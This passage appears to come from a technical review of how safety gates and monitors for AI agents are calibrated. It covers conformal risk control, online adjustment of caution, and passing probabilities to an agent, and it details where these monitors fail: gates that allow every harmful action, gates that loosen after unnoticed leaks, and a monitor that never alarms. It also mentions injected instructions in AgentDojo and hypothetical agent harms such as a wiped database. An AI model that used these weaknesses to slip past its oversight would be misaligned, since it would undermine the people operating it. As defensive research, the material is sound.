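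Replacing the miss rate with total cost in the formula doesn't solve this. Raising the threshold adds misses and removes false blocks, so total cost can go up or down, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can then fail almost completely. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on the method's stability, which roughly means that leaving out one case makes little difference. Stability is automatic for losses that move in only one direction, but not for total cost, so the standard method can limit one kind of error but can't balance two kinds against each other.

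The operator also has to choose the denominator for the limit. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to a gate for agents that operate phones, and limits harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. If nine of 999 labelled actions are harmful and the limit is 1%, the gate can allow every action, because (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) is exactly 1%. This limit is weaker than a limit on the share of executed actions that are harmful. If the gate allows only 200 of 1,000 proposed actions and ten of those are harmful, it meets the 1% limit even though 5% of executed actions are harmful.

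CORA's results show that a controlled gate doesn't necessarily reduce harm. On 150 harmful phone tasks, the harm rate was 4.37% with CORA and 3.58% for the AutoGLM agent without a gate. CORA was much better at recognizing when to intervene, with an F1 score of 85% against 40%. Its rate of needless interventions was 19% on the harmful tasks but 0.4% on ordinary ones.

An operator can set different limits for different kinds of action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does this for the fields of an agent's tool calls, with a separate limit and threshold for each type of field. Each threshold needs its own labelled cases, so the method pools types that have too few. With a calibrated probability, each type would need only its own value of a/(a + b).

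Limits on single actions don't carry over to whole tasks. If a gate wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, independently, a harmless task with ten actions has a 40% chance of at least one false block. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each episode as one case and limits the harm an agent does before the system stops it.

Gao also calibrated on larger units, sets of ten attempts at the same task, but the thresholds still failed on new cases. In AgentDojo, which tests agents on tasks with malicious instructions planted in tool results, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate of 18.7% or higher would have had a probability of about 0.2%, so the two sets probably differed. In a second test, Gao had only 23 harmless cases for calibration, too few to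 support even a 10% limit. The monitor then never raised an alarm, which meets any limit on false alarms but provides no oversight.

### Training a model to meet the limit cheaply

Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, make choosing the threshold part of training. They split each batch of training data in two, use one half to find the threshold that meets the limit, and measure false positives on the other half. The threshold always equals one example's score, so they can compute how changing the model would move it and use that in gradient descent. After training, the builder sets the final threshold on fresh labelled cases, which preserves the guarantee.

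They tested this on a model that marks growths in images of the colon. With a 1% limit on missed pixels, choosing the threshold after ordinary training led to false-positive rates as high as 80%. Including the threshold in training reduced false positives by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the limit, while misses stayed within the limit. Training the model further on log loss and then choosing the threshold still left a high false-positive rate.

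A second test involved a battery that earns money by buying and selling electricity, with a limit on its average loss in the worst cases. Training on the cost of decisions and applying the limit afterwards didn't improve average results, but including the limit in training improved them by 7% to 23%. This supports training for the decision, as long as the training includes the limit. However, this approach has the main drawback of decision-focused learning, because an operator who changes the limit can reset the threshold but may have to retrain the model to keep the gain.

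### Adjusting caution as outcomes arrive

Conformal risk control loses its guarantee when new actions stop resembling the labelled ones. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, avoid that assumption by adjusting the decision rule after every outcome. For a gate, let λ be its level of caution, and let the gate block any action with a score above 1 − λ. After each action, the update is

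λ ← λ + η(loss − α),

where the loss is 1 if the gate allowed a harmful action and 0 otherwise, α is the acceptable average loss, and η sets how fast the gate reacts. With α = 0.01 and η = 0.1, one missed harm raises λ by 0.099, which lowers the threshold by the same amount. Each action without a miss reduces λ by 0.001, so 99 of them undo the change.

The long-run average stays close to α because λ can't keep rising. Once λ reaches 1, the gate blocks everything and the misses stop. If the gate starts at λ = 0, the total number of misses after T actions is at most αT + 11, or 111 after 10,000 actions. This holds even if an attacker picks the actions, provided that full caution prevents harm. It also holds for badly calibrated scores, although a poor monitor will lead to more false blocks.

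Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot crossing a crowded area, using recorded pedestrian movements. The robot adjusted how strongly it avoided people to keep an average distance of at least 2 meters from them. It reached its goal in 16 to 20 seconds, compared with 25 to 27 for a method that tries to cover every uncertainty about where people will walk. That method sometimes stopped the robot because of a wrong prediction about someone too far away to affect its path. The rule ignores such errors, an advantage that supporters of decision-focused learning also claim for their methods.

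At the slowest reaction rate reported for this rule, the robot collided with a pedestrian even though its average distance from the nearest person was 3.3 meters, well above the target. It avoided collisions at the three faster rates. A system can therefore meet a limit on the average without preventing the event the limit was meant to prevent.

This is a serious limitation for a safety gate. At α = 0.01, the rule permits 100 harmful actions in 10,000, so if only 1% of actions are harmful, the gate could allow every harmful one. It tightens only after a miss, which is too late if the miss wiped a production database. The operator also has to learn about losses quickly. If a leaked password goes unnoticed for a month, the gate counts the leak as a clean step and becomes slightly less strict.

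The rule is better suited to errors that are frequent, visible and reversible. An operator could use it to limit needless blocks, which users notice immediately and can usually undo. But λ would fall after each false block, making the gate more permissive whenever users complained, so the gate would need a separate minimum level of caution for dangerous commands. Lekeufack and colleagues also acknowledge that their method guarantees only a limit on losses, not useful decisions.

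### Corrections that stay close to the original prediction

*DFF* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains on decisions while keeping the scores close to the original predictions. It leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small network, trained on decision cost using SPO+, that multiplies each prediction by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

If a builder applies the idea to a gate with a threshold of 0.05 and sets ε to 0.2, only actions with original scores between about 0.042 and 0.063 can cross the threshold. A score of 0.60 can't fall below 0.48, so the gate will still block that action. The builder would also have to replace SPO+, which doesn't suit a gate, with a loss such as the cost-weighted hinge loss.

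Yang and colleagues tested the method on 102 days of data for 105 cities from the ride-hailing company DiDi, which divides a subsidy budget among cities according to how strongly it expects customers to respond. The original model was XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting.

| Method | Regret | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost trained for accuracy | 2.54% | 0.45 |
| Neural network trained on SPO+ | 2.40% | 2.04 |
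| XGBoost with limited corrections | 2.39% | 0.49 |

The corrected model made decisions about as good as those of the network trained on SPO+, and its squared error was less than a quarter of that network's. The method also works when the original model can't be trained by gradient descent. Applied to DiDi's simulation of the market, it reduced regret from 2.79% to 2.11% and increased squared error by less than 1%.

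The gains were much smaller on four synthetic datasets, where the corrections never reduced regret by more than 0.11 percentage points. On one of them, a neural network trained only for accuracy had a regret of 14.5%. The corrected model, whose predictions had to stay close to those of a weaker original model, had a regret of 16.0%.

The same limit would affect the earlier monitor that ranked web requests in the wrong order. It scored the riskier outside requests at 0.028 and the safer inside ones at 0.092. With ε at 0.5, the correction could lower the second score below 0.05 but could raise the first only to 0.042, so the gate would still allow the more dangerous requests. Correcting both decisions would take an ε of about 0.8, which would allow the corrected scores to be far from the original probabilities.

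If costs change, the operator can discard the correction and go back to the original scores, which answers the objection that decision-focused training ties a monitor to one set of costs. But the correction depends on harmful examples near the threshold, and there may be very few.

### Giving the agent both the probability and the costs

In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), a separate estimator first produces probabilities. A language model agent then receives these with the cost of each action and reasons about what to do. Because the estimator fixes the probabilities first, costs stated in the agent's prompt can't change them, unlike in Kudum and colleagues' tests, where stated costs did change the probabilities.

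The first test used a puzzle in which one of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can guess immediately or check a box first, which multiplies its eventual reward by a discount factor. If box B has a 68% chance of holding the prize and the discount factor is 0.2, the agent should guess B, for an expected reward of 0.68, because checking first would leave it with at most 0.2. The small model Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 94% of 100 puzzles when it received the probabilities and in 23% when it didn't. When it received the probabilities but didn't reason step by step, it followed the best strategy in 20%. The model couldn't have worked out the best strategy without the probabilities, so this test shows that it can use them, but not that calibration improved its decisions.

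The other two tests used estimated probabilities. In one, the agent chose between answering a factual question from memory and looking up the answer at a cost. Isotonic regression reduced the expected calibration error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.618 to 0.029, but giving the agent the corrected confidence raised its average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293.

In the other task, the agent had to open data files whose format it could only guess from their names, and it could test a guess before running its code in exchange for a penalty. Ding and colleagues trained one agent on reward that included these penalties, and another on the same reward with estimated probabilities in its prompt. The first agent always ran a test before its code, regardless of the relative sizes of the penalties, while the second adapted to them. The second agent's average reward was 0.268, compared with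 0.259 for the first, with a clear advantage at two of the four penalty settings and no detectable difference at the others. The probabilities therefore helped a little even when the agent was trained on the outcomes of its decisions.

Wrong probabilities lowered the reward more than uninformative ones. The reward fell to 0.251 when Ding and colleagues replaced the estimates with equal probabilities for every format, and to 0.203 when they gave 95% confidence to wrong formats. A monitor that gives high confidence to wrong risk estimates could mislead an agent in the same way, and the method does not check whether the agent's reasoning is sound.

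This kind of reasoning is unnecessary for a gate that only allows or blocks. It is more useful when a monitor has several ways to learn more before deciding, such as reading the script an agent wants to run, asking the user what they meant, or trying the command on a copy of the data.
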